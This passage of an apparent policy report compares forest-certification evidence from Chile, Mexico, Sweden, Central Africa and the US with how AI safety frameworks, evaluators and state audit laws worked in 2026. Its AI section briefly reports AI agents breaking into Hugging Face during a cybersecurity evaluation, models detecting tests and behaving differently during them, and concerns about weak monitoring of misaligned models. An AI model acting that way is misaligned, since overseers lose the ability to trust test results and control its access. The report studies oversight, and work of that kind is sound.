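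The third was a moratorium that grew out of a campaign. In 2002 ForestEthics ran an advertisement in the New York Times urging Americans to buy only FSC-certified Chilean timber. Home Depot helped bring the two sides together, and in 2003 Chile's two largest forestry companies, Arauco and CMPC, agreed with ten environmental groups not to clear natural forest on their land. A third company made a similar agreement in 2007. The participants then owned 64% of Chile's plantations.

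Heilmayr and Lambin (2016), in *Impacts of nonstate, market-driven governance on Chilean forests*, compared the three. They used land-use maps to calculate how quickly each timber company property lost natural forest to plantations from 1986 to 2001 and from 2001 to 2011. They then matched properties on physical, geographic and economic features and compared how their rates changed between the two periods. The table shows the estimated effect on the annual rate of conversion.

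| Arrangement the property had joined | Estimated effect (percentage points a year) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| FSC only | −0.87 | −1.24 to −0.50 |
| Moratorium only | −0.51 | −0.81 to −0.20 |
| CERTFOR only | No significant reduction | |
| Any of the three, alone or combined | −0.34 | −0.63 to −0.04 |

The FSC effect is substantial, since company properties had converted an average of 2.35% of their natural forest a year in the earlier period. In direct comparisons, both FSC and the moratorium reduced conversion more than CERTFOR did. FSC also reduced it more than the moratorium did, but that result was weaker when the researchers accounted for the influence of neighbouring properties.

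The combined effect of the three arrangements, a 2% to 23% cut in the rate of conversion, is less certain. A company may own many properties and change its policy on all of them at once, so those properties don't provide independent evidence. When Heilmayr and Lambin allowed for this, the combined effect was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.17). The separate effects of FSC and the moratorium remained significant in all three versions of the analysis.

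The written bans on future conversion were roughly the same, so comparing the texts alone would not have predicted such different results. Heilmayr and Lambin suggest that cooperation may explain the difference, though they don't claim to have proved this from only three arrangements. Nearly all the companies that FSC certified in its first five years in Chile had helped to write its Chilean standard, whereas CERTFOR's founders had left environmental groups out.

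There are other possible explanations. FSC also restricted the certification of plantations that had replaced natural forest, so a company that cleared more land risked being unable to certify the new plantation. FSC's early members were already converting less forest than other participants before they joined. The method allows for that difference, but companies willing to work with environmentalists might have reduced their clearing further anyway.

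All three arrangements were meant to end conversion, but none did. Over the 25 years, owners converted about 124,000 hectares of natural forest on the properties studied, and the three arrangements together saved about 3,800 hectares. This comparison is somewhat biased against the arrangements because the later period began in 2001, several years before some companies made a commitment.

The arrangements did at least cover land where a lot of forest was at risk. Before they began, participating properties were losing a net 1.83% of their natural forest a year, more than twice the rate for central Chile as a whole. Governments, by contrast, often create parks in remote places that few people want to clear. Heilmayr and Lambin also found little sign that companies had shifted forest conversion to neighbouring land. Uncertified properties close to participants converted forest at about the same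 rate as those more than four kilometres away. They couldn't rule out effects further away.

Chile also provides some evidence that competition can strengthen an industry scheme. Early outside reviews found CERTFOR's protection of natural forest weak, but its final plantation standard clearly limited conversion. Arauco and CMPC first supported CERTFOR as an alternative to FSC, but after continued criticism both sought FSC certification as well. Combining commitments did not clearly help, however. In some versions of the analysis, FSC certification alone reduced conversion more than FSC certification combined with the moratorium.

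### Mexico and other tropical forests

In Mexico, where communities own most of the forest, Blackman and colleagues found no detectable effect of FSC certification on deforestation. The 2015 version of their study covered 64 forests that held an FSC certificate at some point and 2,946 that never did. The researchers used satellite images to measure clearing in each year from 2001 to 2012 and matched each certified forest with similar uncertified ones in the same region. They looked for effects before the first certificate, during its five-year term and in later years. The published version, *Does eco-certification stem tropical deforestation?* (2018), reaches the same conclusion.

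This doesn't prove that the effect was zero. Some certificates covered only part of a property, but the researchers could measure clearing only for the whole. Certification may also have changed how communities logged without changing how much forest they cleared, and Blackman and colleagues say their results don't rule out effects on forest management.

Certification's early promoters in Mexico concentrated on forests that were already well managed, not on those with serious deforestation or illegal logging, which may explain why it had little effect on clearing. In an earlier analysis, Blackman and co-authors examined more than 1,000 corrections that auditors had demanded from 35 Mexican forests and found that most concerned minor procedural matters.

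Results from other tropical countries are mixed. According to Blackman and colleagues, Miteva and co-authors found that FSC certification reduced deforestation in Indonesian Borneo but increased perforation, meaning small gaps inside the forest. Master's theses on Peru and Cameroon found no reduction in deforestation. In northern Honduras, loggers in certified forests used less harmful methods, but fewer young trees grew back there than in conventional forests.

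The Brazilian Amazon has produced a more favourable result. In *Inviting oversight*, Rana and Sills (2024) compared FSC-certified forests in Pará and Rondônia from 2001 to 2019 with forests that were designated for sustainable management but were uncertified or not yet certified. After they adjusted for systematic initial differences between the two groups, certification still reduced the probability of deforestation. The comparison is demanding because the uncertified forests were also supposed to be managed sustainably.

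Certification can prevent clearing only where owners would otherwise have cleared more. That fits the Chilean companies, which were converting a lot of forest, and the Mexican communities, which were chosen for their good management. But there are too few studies to tell whether this explains the differences between countries in general.

### Sweden: neither scheme made a difference

Family-owned land in Sweden provides another test of both kinds of scheme. Sweden's big forest companies all have FSC certificates, so there are no uncertified ones to compare them with, but most small owners have no certificate. Swedish law requires owners to spare sensitive habitats, buffer zones and unusual trees when they fell a stand. State inspectors measure these areas on a random sample of sites before felling and again about a year later.

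Swedish research reviewed by Blackman and colleagues found that neither FSC nor PEFC certification reduced breaches of these rules. Inspectors of 763 sites felled between 1999 and 2011 found damage to protected features on 62% of certified sites and 66% of uncertified ones. Adjusting for year and county turns that small advantage into an estimated increase in breaches of about one percentage point, with a margin of error of about eight points either way. Only 53 of the sites had FSC certification alone and 75 had PEFC alone, so the sample could easily have missed a moderate difference between the schemes.

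The Swedish standards also require owners to leave at least ten trees and three high stumps per hectare, which provide food and shelter for wildlife. On land whose owners were certified at some point, about two thirds of the felled sites had too few trees and almost four fifths had too few high stumps. Some of these owners may have felled the trees before they were certified. Even so, many owners appear not to have followed the rules, which is what one would expect if some auditors were lenient.

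Certification could also add little for protected habitats, because FSC's and PEFC's requirements were similar and largely repeated the law. The American FSC and SFI standards differ more, so the Swedish result doesn't show that they would perform equally well.

### Elephants and hunters in Central Africa

In the rainforests of Central Africa, logging companies usually take selected trees and leave the rest standing, so satellite images of clearing miss much of the harm. Logging roads let hunters into places they could not easily reach before. FSC-certified companies try to limit hunting by closing old roads, banning the transport of wild meat, giving workers access to other meat and sending out rangers.

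In *FSC-certified forest management benefits large mammals compared to non-FSC*, Zwerts, Sterck and colleagues (2024) paired seven FSC-certified logging concessions in Gabon and the Republic of Congo with seven nearby ones that had no FSC certificate. Camera traps at 474 locations took nearly 1.3 million photographs, in which the researchers identified 55 mammal species.

| Animals | Encounter rate in FSC concessions compared with the others |
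|---|---|
| All mammals | 1.5 times as high |
| Over 100 kg | 2.7 times |
| 30 to 100 kg | 2.5 times |
| 10 to 30 kg | 3.5 times |
| Under 10 kg | No difference |
| Forest elephants | 2.5 times |

The overall difference only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.041), but the differences for animals over 10 kg were much clearer. They fit the explanation that certification reduced hunting, since hunters prefer large animals, which recover more slowly from losses. The researchers also found fewer signs of hunting in the FSC concessions. Encounter rates for large mammals there were similar to published figures for protected areas in the region, although Zwerts and colleagues still give priority to keeping forests unlogged where the law is well enforced.

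The concessions in each pair were similar in altitude and in distance from roads, rivers, villages and protected areas. But the study has no animal counts from before certification, so it can't rule out that companies that already controlled hunting were the ones that sought certificates. The cameras also can't fully distinguish more animals from animals that move around more, though Zwerts and colleagues think movement is unlikely to explain such consistent differences.

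The study provides good evidence that large mammals do better in FSC concessions than in nearby non-FSC concessions, and weaker evidence that certification is the cause. It doesn't test whether an industry-created scheme could achieve the same result. Zwerts and colleagues recommend either FSC certification or equally strict rules and controls.

### Comparisons of whole countries

Some recent studies compare countries instead of individual forests, with conflicting results. In *Does forest management certification halt forest loss at country level?*, Dröge, Depoorter and colleagues (2025) examined FSC and PEFC certification worldwide and found no significant association between a country's certified area and a reduction in its forest loss. FSC reports that Inoussa Boubacar and Yaya Sissoko studied 70 countries from 2000 to 2021 and found that FSC certification helps maintain and increase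 forest cover, especially in lower-middle-income countries.

Kadam looked at threatened species in 91 countries between 2008 and 2019. When FSC's share of a country's forest rose by one percentage point, the share of species under threat was lower by roughly 0.1 to 0.15 percentage points, though Kadam does not claim that certification caused the difference.

National figures are poorly suited to detecting whether certification reduces forest loss on certified land. Suppose certified forests make up 5% of a country's forest, all forests are losing trees at the same rate, and certification halves the loss on certified land. The national loss would fall by only 2.5%, which a change in crop prices or a bad fire season could easily hide. Dröge and colleagues acknowledge that national totals may conceal regional effects, and they call for more detailed public data on where certified forests are.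 National totals are more useful for judging whether certification alone could stop deforestation, and Dröge and colleagues conclude that countries also need other measures.

### Very little evidence on SFI

Research on SFI mostly concerns what loggers, mills and landowners do, not the condition of forests. Blackman and colleagues summarise two favourable American studies from 2005. Simpson and co-authors found that loggers followed official guidelines significantly more often when they delivered wood to an SFI-certified mill. Hagan and co-authors found that landowners certified by either SFI or FSC had stronger biodiversity practices than uncertified ones.

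Neither study corrected for self-selection. If a mill already insisted on careful logging before it joined SFI, its earlier policy would look like an effect of SFI. In 2012 Moore and co-authors surveyed certified forest managers in the United States and Canada by email and concluded that both schemes had led to substantial changes in forest management. The survey addresses more directly whether certification changed management, but managers who have paid for a certificate may exaggerate what it achieved.

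Kadam studied SFI's fibre sourcing standard for mills in the state of Georgia. Every two or three years, state foresters check how closely loggers follow voluntary guidelines for protecting water and soil. Kadam combined about 2,500 of these checks, made between 2002 and 2019, with estimates of where each mill bought its wood. The estimated buying area extended 45 miles from an inland mill and 65 miles from a coastal one.

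The unadjusted figures are unfavourable to SFI. In 2019 loggers followed an average of 97.6% of the guidelines at sites outside the buying area of any certified mill, but 93.7% at sites where three or more of these areas overlapped. The sites may also differ in other ways, so Kadam adjusted for ownership, altitude, streams, harvest area and mill size.

After these adjustments, an additional certified mill buying wood in an area raised compliance there by 0.39 percentage points. But an additional certified mill in neighbouring areas lowered it by 0.37 points, perhaps because mills were competing for the same trained loggers. The net gain of 0.02 points is far smaller than the margin of error on either estimate. Dwivedi and co-authors had earlier estimated that compliance was about 2% higher within the buying areas of certified mills.

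Compliance in Georgia had already risen from 65% in 1991 to around 90% by the mid-2000s, which left little room for improvement. SFI's sourcing programme grew during those years and may have contributed, but Kadam's data begin too late to test this. Kadam also didn't model why some mills seek certification and others don't, so self-selection could still affect the results.

A logger's compliance with guidelines at a stream crossing doesn't show whether fish returned to the stream. The Georgia study also doesn't cover SFI's forest management standard, which applies to most SFI-certified land. Nobody seems to have compared that land with similar uncertified land over time, so there is no good evidence on whether SFI has protected any forest that owners would otherwise have damaged.

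### The complaint to Canada's Competition Bureau

SFI's opponents in Canada have instead argued that its label misleads buyers. In 2022 the environmental law group Ecojustice filed a complaint with the Competition Bureau, which enforces the ban on false or misleading claims about products. Ecojustice acted for Greenpeace Canada, the Wilderness Committee and several other organizations. The groups want SFI to stop calling its certification "sustainable", publish a correction and pay a fine of $10 million.

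Critics of SFI argue that its standard does not require any specific environmental outcome, partly because many of its rules only require a company to have a programme. On this view, the label could mislead buyers even if every auditor worked perfectly. Torrance Coste of the Wilderness Committee told Corporate Knights that some of the biggest clearcuts in the rarest old-growth forests are in SFI-certified operations. If so, SFI allows logging that many buyers would not call sustainable, although this doesn't show that certified companies do more harm by logging than others do.

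SFI's six-page answer described its balanced board and its regular revisions of the standard. It called its standards "internationally recognized methodologies" and argued that disagreement among experts doesn't make a methodology false or misleading. That is a reasonable defence against the charge that SFI invented its standard to deceive people. But a sound procedure for writing rules doesn't show what the rules achieve in a forest, and most buyers probably think "sustainable" refers to those results. FSC had avoided much of this difficulty by claiming only that forests were "well-managed".

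SFI's point about recognised methodologies became more important in June 2024, when Parliament amended the Competition Act. Businesses now had to be able to support claims about the environmental benefits of their activities with an internationally recognised methodology, and claims about the environmental benefits of a product with an adequate and proper test. From June 2025, private groups could ask the Competition Tribunal for permission to bring cases. In November 2025 the government proposed dropping the methodology requirement and restricting private cases over environmental claims. The general ban on misleading claims predates these changes.

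The Bureau opened an investigation, but about three years after the complaint, Ecojustice had heard nothing from it apart from one meeting near the start. The law requires the Bureau to keep its work confidential, so it would not discuss the case with Corporate Knights. SFI told the magazine that the Bureau had taken no enforcement action. The delay may mean that the evidence is weak, the question is difficult or the Bureau is slow, so it does not show which side is right.

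### PEFC UK changes its claims

*Tree-mendous defeat for greenwashing* (Speare-Cole, 2026) describes a British complaint about PEFC that led to a change more quickly. The complaint began with a report on Malaysian timber that Friends of the Earth published in March 2026 with RimbaWatch, a Malaysian think tank.

The two groups examined wood certified under the Malaysian Timber Certification Scheme, which PEFC endorses. British retailers and builders' merchants sell this wood. The groups reported large-scale conversion and logging in ecologically sensitive areas within certified forests in Peninsular Malaysia, and warned of threats to corridors used by the critically endangered Malayan tiger. They also said complaints from the Orang Asli, the peninsula's Indigenous peoples, were routinely dismissed.

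The Malaysian Timber Certification Council, which runs the scheme, defended it and questioned the report's credibility. It raised concerns about misrepresentations and the groups' use of data, and asked them to edit the report to be more responsible and factual. If the groups are right that certified forests were cleared, certification does not guarantee that a forest will be protected from clearing. But that would not show whether the scheme reduces clearing, because uncertified forests nearby may have lost more.

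Friends of the Earth then complained to the Advertising Standards Authority (ASA), Britain's advertising watchdog, that PEFC UK's website and two paid search advertisements exaggerated the environmental and social benefits of certification. The website had said that certification "proves" that products come from sustainably managed forests, recycled material or other controlled sources, and that they are "good for the environment, people, and the economy".

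PEFC UK agreed to remove the claims, and the ASA closed the case without a formal ruling. PEFC UK now says on its website that the material comes from PEFC-certified forests or from suppliers assessed against PEFC's standards. It also removed a statement that the standards respect the rights and traditions of Indigenous people. Its executive director, John Kirkby, said the organisation had followed general ASA guidance to make its wording clearer, and that the changes did not mean it accepted the allegations.

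PEFC UK no longer promises that the products are good for forests or people, so an audit can support the new wording much more easily than the old. The ASA never decided whether the old claims were false. Its case concerned advertising, so it did not require Malaysian companies to change how they log. The British government said it would consider the report's findings in its consultation on deforestation linked to timber and other goods.

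## Who writes and checks AI safety standards in 2026?

Forest owners are certified against another organisation's rules, but the companies that build the most capable AI systems, known as frontier developers, mostly write their own safety rules. Outside evaluators check some of the results, usually at a company's invitation. Illinois will require annual audits from 2028. California and Connecticut have passed laws under which the state approves evaluators, but companies do not have to hire one.

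### The documents that serve as standards

In a safety framework, a developer states which dangerous abilities it will test its models for, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and what safeguards it will add if it finds them. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first version of its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. Anthropic (2026) calls it a "voluntary framework". California law now requires large developers to write and publish a safety framework, but lets them decide much of its content.

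Three other documents come from outside any single company.

| Document | Who drafted it | Who can change it | What it mainly sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| A developer's safety framework | The developer | The developer | The company's own danger thresholds and procedures |
| Frontier Model Forum guidance | An industry body and its member companies | The same body | Suggested procedures |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | Independent experts, in a process run by the European Commission | The Commission's AI Office organises revisions | Procedures, with each company defining its acceptable risk |
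| ISO/IEC 42001 | An international committee of national standards bodies | The same bodies, by vote | Management procedures |

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023. Its members don't have to follow its guidance, which covers topics such as how to write a framework or run a safety test. The EU code, published in 2025, matters more because a company that signs it can use it to show compliance with the EU's AI Act. Companies that decline to sign, as Meta did, must show compliance in some other way.

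ISO/IEC 42001 is the closest of the four to an ordinary certification standard because accredited firms audit companies against it. Like ISO 14001, it covers only a company's management system, so a company can be certified without showing that any particular model is safe.

All four documents therefore deal mostly with process. Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues (*Closing the AI Trust Gap*, 2026) argue that buyers also need evidence of outcomes, much as a car has to pass safety tests however carefully the factory built it. They explain that outcomes are difficult to certify because capable models can increasingly detect a test and behave differently during it, and because some harms appear only after many people have used a system.

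### Anthropic rewrites its pause rule

GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the original version of Anthropic's framework defined capability levels and the safeguards each required. Until February 2026, the framework committed Anthropic to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. This rule was closer to a required result than most of the framework, although Anthropic itself judged which safeguards were adequate.

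On 24 February the company released version 3.0 and dropped its unilateral commitment to pause. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that the company replaced the old trigger with more flexible responses. One executive told Time magazine that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead".

Many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely thought it had broken its word when it revised its pause rule, according to the essay *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. Anthropic published the new text and explained its reasons. But the rule bound the company only as long as the company kept it, and nobody outside could block the revision.

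Anthropic lists three more versions of the framework up to 26 May, which makes four in about three months. Some of these revisions may have been small, but an outside reviewer would still have needed to know which version applied on a given date.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) also provides for risk reports, in which the company assesses the dangers of its own models, and for external review of those reports. Anthropic wrote both the rules under review and, in the same policy, the rules for selecting reviewers, giving them access and making redactions.

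### Evaluators work on the companies' terms

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, published several reviews of Anthropic's risk reporting in the autumn of 2026. In October it examined the company's claim that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models (those that pursue aims their developers did not intend) was low. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models had limited abilities rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. METR called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

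METR had also seen examples that were left out of the public report, and these led it to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Someone who read only the public report would probably have been too reassured.

In November METR used internal data to estimate how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. It concluded that the company's August risk report had understated the acceleration. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that publishing it could help other developers move faster. That concern may be legitimate, but the redactions prevent outsiders from checking much of the reasoning behind METR's conclusion.

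These reviews show that evaluators who depend on a company for access can still publish unwelcome findings. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) cites reports that developers have limited other evaluators' access to details of their models and demanded results at very short notice. Outside evaluations typically happen when a developer agrees to one or commissions and pays for it, so the developer largely controls the terms.

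An evaluator can also depend on a developer for computing power. In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. METR investigated and used about $400,000 in free credits from OpenAI to run OpenAI's models. According to *California is deciding who may verify AI*, an article on California state senator Jerry McNerney's website, METR did the analysis with a model from the same family as one involved in the attack.

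In September 2026, under public and political pressure, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to embed outside evaluators in their companies. Kalkar and colleagues report that these evaluators would have "employee-like" privileges and see models before release. Anthropic then partnered with the consulting firm Accenture to create an evaluation business.

Embedding evaluators inside companies could help with the access problem, because the evaluators can then read internal documents and question staff. It doesn't settle who decides what evaluators may publish, and disputes over publication had begun by November. The companies made these promises voluntarily, so they could withdraw them.

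Another difficulty is the small number of qualified people. Kalkar and colleagues cite research that found evaluators and frontier company staff often move in the same social circles and hold similar views about which AI risks matter. An evaluator with no financial tie to a company may therefore overlook the same problems as its staff. Kalkar and colleagues, who are all affiliated with an evaluation foundation, want evaluators to study everyday uses of AI as well as catastrophic risks, which would also create more work for organisations like theirs.

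### Illinois makes audits compulsory

American lawmakers have started to give evaluators a formal role. Several bills use the term independent verification organisation (IVO) for a body that a government licenses or designates to assess AI systems or developers against stated criteria. The table shows the main measures, and its federal entries come from Kalkar and colleagues.

| Measure | Status in late 2026 | Who must undergo an assessment | Who approves the assessors |
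|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Law since July | Large frontier developers, every year from 2028 | Nobody |
| California SB 813 | Law since September | Nobody | Government Operations Agency |
| Connecticut HB 5222 | Law since May, with a pilot from October 2027 | Nobody | Department of Consumer Protection |
| Great American Artificial Intelligence Act | Discussion draft | Frontier models, twice a year | Mainly the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation |
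| FRONTIER AI Act | Bill in Congress | Very large frontier developers, twice a year | US Department of Commerce |

The Illinois law generally follows the California and New York laws on frontier AI, but it is the only one of the three that requires an independent audit, according to the law firm Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026).

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* applies its audit rule to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and, with their affiliates, earn more than $500 million a year. From January 2028, these developers must publish a safety framework for catastrophic risks and follow it. The Act defines a catastrophic risk as the risk that a model will materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or destroys more than $1 billion of property. The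 definition covers only incidents in which the model helps create or release a weapon of mass destruction, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escapes human control.

The framework must describe how the company approaches ten subjects, including danger thresholds, safeguards and the security of unreleased models. The Act doesn't set any thresholds itself. Suppose a company's framework promises to add safeguards once a model can complete six of the ten steps in making a dangerous virus. The auditor can check whether the company ran the test and added the safeguards. If the company raises the threshold to eight steps, it must publish the new framework and a justification within 30 days. The next audit would check compliance with the new threshold, but the Act doesn't ask the auditor to decide whether eight steps is safe.

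In the Illinois audits, the auditor reports on whether the developer has substantially complied with the Act's section on frameworks and disclosure. The report must also describe any material deviations and assess the company's internal controls in detail. It doesn't have to include the auditor's own estimate of how dangerous the company's models are. Kalkar and colleagues describe the audits as being for "catastrophic risk assessments", which doesn't match the Act's text.

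The developer chooses the auditor and pays the fee. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the payment can't depend on the result. But nothing in the audit provisions stops a company from replacing an auditor after a critical report, so auditors have the same reason to be lenient as forestry auditors do. The Act requires auditors to have "demonstrated competence" and to follow generally accepted auditing standards, but it doesn't assign a public body to approve auditors.

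Auditors are entitled to all the materials they reasonably need, including unredacted versions of documents the company has published. This is a stronger right than evaluators have under a voluntary arrangement. The company can still require auditors to read the material on its premises and forbid them to copy it or take notes.

Within 30 days of receiving the auditor's report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. The company makes the first decision about what to redact. It may remove information to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow.

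### California and Connecticut approve evaluators

California's SB 813 concerns the evaluators themselves. The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), requires the state's Government Operations Agency to publish criteria for IVOs by 1 January 2028. Applicants must show competence and disclose the tests and methods they plan to use. The agency must also write procedures for suspending or ending a designation for reasons such as a conflict of interest or poor cybersecurity.

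The legislation requires the agency to have its criteria and procedures ready by 2028. It sets no date by which an evaluator must be designated, although Kalkar and colleagues say that would-be IVOs must receive their designation by 2028. It also states that no developer has to engage an IVO. According to Kalkar and colleagues, a related law, AB 1405, will require AI auditors to register with the state by 2029.

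An IVO in California may accept payment at market rates from the company it assesses, as long as the fee doesn't depend on the result. It must report each year to the agency and the legislature on its methods and relevant changes to its funding. The law doesn't require it to publish its assessments, so a company could keep an unfavourable one private unless another rule or a contract requires disclosure.

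The agency has to consult working groups when it develops its criteria, and these groups include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. So the companies will help shape the criteria for their evaluators, but the agency makes the decision.

An earlier version of the bill gave companies a stronger reason to take part. If somebody sued over harm caused by a certified model, the court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the plaintiff proved otherwise (CalMatters, *SB 813*, 2026). Lawmakers removed this provision, and under the final law an audit that follows the state's standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" such a case.

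Fathom was the organisation behind the bill, according to the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026). Fathom's survey found that 67% of Americans had a positive impression of the IVO model, but Fathom campaigns for that model, so the figure warrants some caution.

Senator Jerry McNerney's office calls SB 813 the first law of its kind in the nation. Connecticut had already passed its pilot in May, but California's law takes effect earlier, in January 2027.

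The Connecticut pilot runs from October 2027 to March 2031 and allows no more than five IVOs. Under the Connecticut General Assembly's *Public Act No. 26-100* (2026), each applicant proposes its own definition of acceptable risk, along with measurements and target levels, and the Department of Consumer Protection decides which applicants to approve. Two approved IVOs could therefore verify models against different levels of acceptable risk. This gives IVOs a larger role than Kalkar and colleagues describe when they say that IVOs will assess AI systems against risk standards set by the state.

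The department can withdraw its approval if a verified model causes harm that an IVO's programme was supposed to prevent and the harm reveals a serious weakness in the programme. This gives evaluators a reason to care about outcomes, although the penalty comes only after someone has been hurt.

A verified company in Connecticut can use its verification as evidence if a private party sues it for personal injury or property damage, but only for the harms the IVO assessed. It can't use the evidence against the state. The Connecticut Office of Legislative Research's *OLR Bill Analysis sHB 5222* (2026) interprets the law as denying this benefit to a company that acted recklessly, misled the IVO or failed to make a correction the IVO required.

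The state must evaluate the pilot by the end of 2028, 15 months after it starts. By then the state may know how many companies have volunteered, but it will probably have little evidence on whether verification prevents harm.

### The proposals in Congress

The two federal proposals would make assessments compulsory and require assessors to hold government licences. Kalkar and colleagues report that the discussion draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, which appeared in June 2026, would override some state AI laws and protect IVOs from lawsuits except for wilful misconduct. This protection would let evaluators publish critical findings with less fear of being sued, but would also make careless evaluators harder to hold to account.

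The FRONTIER AI Act, which members of both parties introduced in July, would also have the Center for AI Standards and Innovation develop evaluation methods and standards. Evaluators would then have public standards to apply as well as a developer's own framework. Congress has passed neither measure.

Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill, which Politico published in October. According to Kalkar and colleagues, the draft would let the government act only if an evaluation found an imminent catastrophic risk from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a loss of control that could kill 50 or more people or cause $1 billion in damage. Illinois uses similar figures, but to define the risks that a company must plan for rather than to limit when the government may intervene.

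The Next Web reported in October that Anthropic's draft would let evaluators work without a licence and would require the government to go to court to block a model. Safety advocates considered the draft weaker than the main bill before Congress. It would also override some state laws, but Anthropic called that wording "not precise enough" and said it would rewrite it.

### A proposal for auditing the auditors

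In January 2026, before any of these state laws passed, *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposed a more complete system. Auditors would cover deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by AI systems, information security, and social harms such as addiction to AI. They would look at the whole company, including models it uses only internally, because a model can do harm before its developer releases it.

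Audits can be more or less thorough, so Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) that tell readers how much confidence to place in a finding:

- AAL-1 matches the best practice at the time of the proposal. Auditors rely heavily on information from the company and can mainly describe the properties of a particular system. Brundage and colleagues recommend it as a starting point for frontier AI in general.
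- AAL-2 gives auditors more non-public information, makes them less dependent on the company's statements and covers risks across the company. It is the near-term goal for the most advanced developers.
- AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet feasible. At AAL-4, auditors could rule out the possibility that the company had deceived them about anything important.

For example, a developer might say that it monitors everything its models do on its internal computers. At AAL-1, an auditor might have to accept the developer's description of that monitoring. At AAL-2, the auditor could inspect internal records and interview staff, but a developer determined to hide something might still succeed.

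Brundage and colleagues also want audit findings to expire when the facts behind them change. A new model or a serious incident would prompt another review, and automated checks would run between the main audits. Otherwise, an annual audit like the one Illinois requires could describe a model the company has already replaced.

The proposal calls for a non-profit body to supervise the auditors, like the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which oversees the firms that audit companies listed on American stock exchanges. The body could revoke an auditor's accreditation, and the government would approve its standards. California's agency will have a similar power over the IVOs it designates, but a company can avoid those IVOs by hiring another auditor. A company could also satisfy the Illinois law with an auditor that California had refused to designate, if the auditor met Illinois's conditions.

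The proposal would require auditors to disclose their financial relationships and wait before moving between auditing and the AI industry. Standard contracts would make it harder for companies to look for a lenient auditor. Brundage and colleagues haven't settled on a replacement for fees paid by the audited company, but they say alternatives need urgent study. Some contributors work for evaluation organisations such as METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which could gain business from compulsory audits but would also come under the new supervision.

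Kalkar and colleagues go further. They propose a central fund, so that a company doesn't pay its evaluator directly, and an arbitration authority to make the final decision on which information a company must hand over. They would also let an evaluator report that it had too little evidence to reach a conclusion, so that a company couldn't improve its result by withholding information.

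## What does the forest record imply for safety standards that AI companies write?

The history of forest certification suggests that AI companies will write standards on most of the subjects their critics raise and accept some outside checks, but will avoid rules that could delay a profitable model unless customers or governments insist on them. The comparison has limits, because forestry involves many more companies than AI, changes more slowly and is easier to measure.

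### Three relationships with government

In *Governing AI through ethical standards* (2022), Auld, Casovan and colleagues drew on private sustainability schemes to describe three pathways for private AI rules. Companies and campaigners may use such rules to fend off government regulation, to push governments to adopt particular rules, or to lead by showing governments what is possible. The table applies these pathways to forestry and AI. The classifications are this report's judgements, except for that of the Responsible AI Institute's programme.

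| Pathway | Forestry | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Oppose and fend off | The American timber industry's creation of SFI | Three developers' plan for a standards body without government oversight |
| Engage and push | SFI supporters' campaign for state rules that treat all schemes equally | The Responsible AI Institute's certification programme, and Anthropic's draft bill |
| Lead and inspire | FSC's rules for forests worldwide | Early safety frameworks, before California required them |

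SFI mostly fits the first pathway, because the industry association wanted to improve the political climate for forestry. FSC comes closest to leading, although its founders aimed more at buyers than at governments.

Auld and colleagues found in 2022 that "engaging and pushing" was the main pathway in AI. In *RAI Institute is published in the Journal of European Public Policy!*, the Responsible AI Institute gives its own work as an example. It developed a certification programme with an alliance run by the World Economic Forum and helped write international standards. Two of the four researchers worked at the institute, so they had an interest in how readers saw such programmes.

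They also expected that growing demand for regulation, or a prominent AI failure, could change the pattern. Events in 2026 fit that expectation. In September, OpenAI confirmed that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body as public fear of AI was rising, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The Information's *Inside the AI Industry’s Behind-the-Scenes Push to Police Itself* reports that the talks had started before Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly called for companies to coordinate their testing and auditing.

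*Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies first wanted federal oversight. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* says they then decided to go ahead without it and hoped to launch the standards body by the end of the year or early in 2027.

At the end of September, six companies also signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" with the White House. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes it as a four-point plan based on independent audits and strong internal controls, and as a sign that the United States will stick to self-regulation.

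This looks like an attempt to fend off regulation, though the federal government was hardly threatening strict rules. The companies may have been thinking of state laws and the bills in Congress. Or they may have turned to private rules because Congress had not acted, much as environmental groups did after governments failed to agree on a forest treaty in Rio.

### Subjects before limits

The next four arguments are this report's inferences from research on forest certification, which was not about AI. They need separate support from evidence of what AI companies do.

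Anyone can check whether a safety standard covers a subject such as biological weapons, and adding a section on that subject costs a company little. A limit that stops the company from releasing a model could cost it a great deal. Companies that control the text of a standard will therefore tend to add the subjects their critics raise before they accept the most expensive limits their critics propose.

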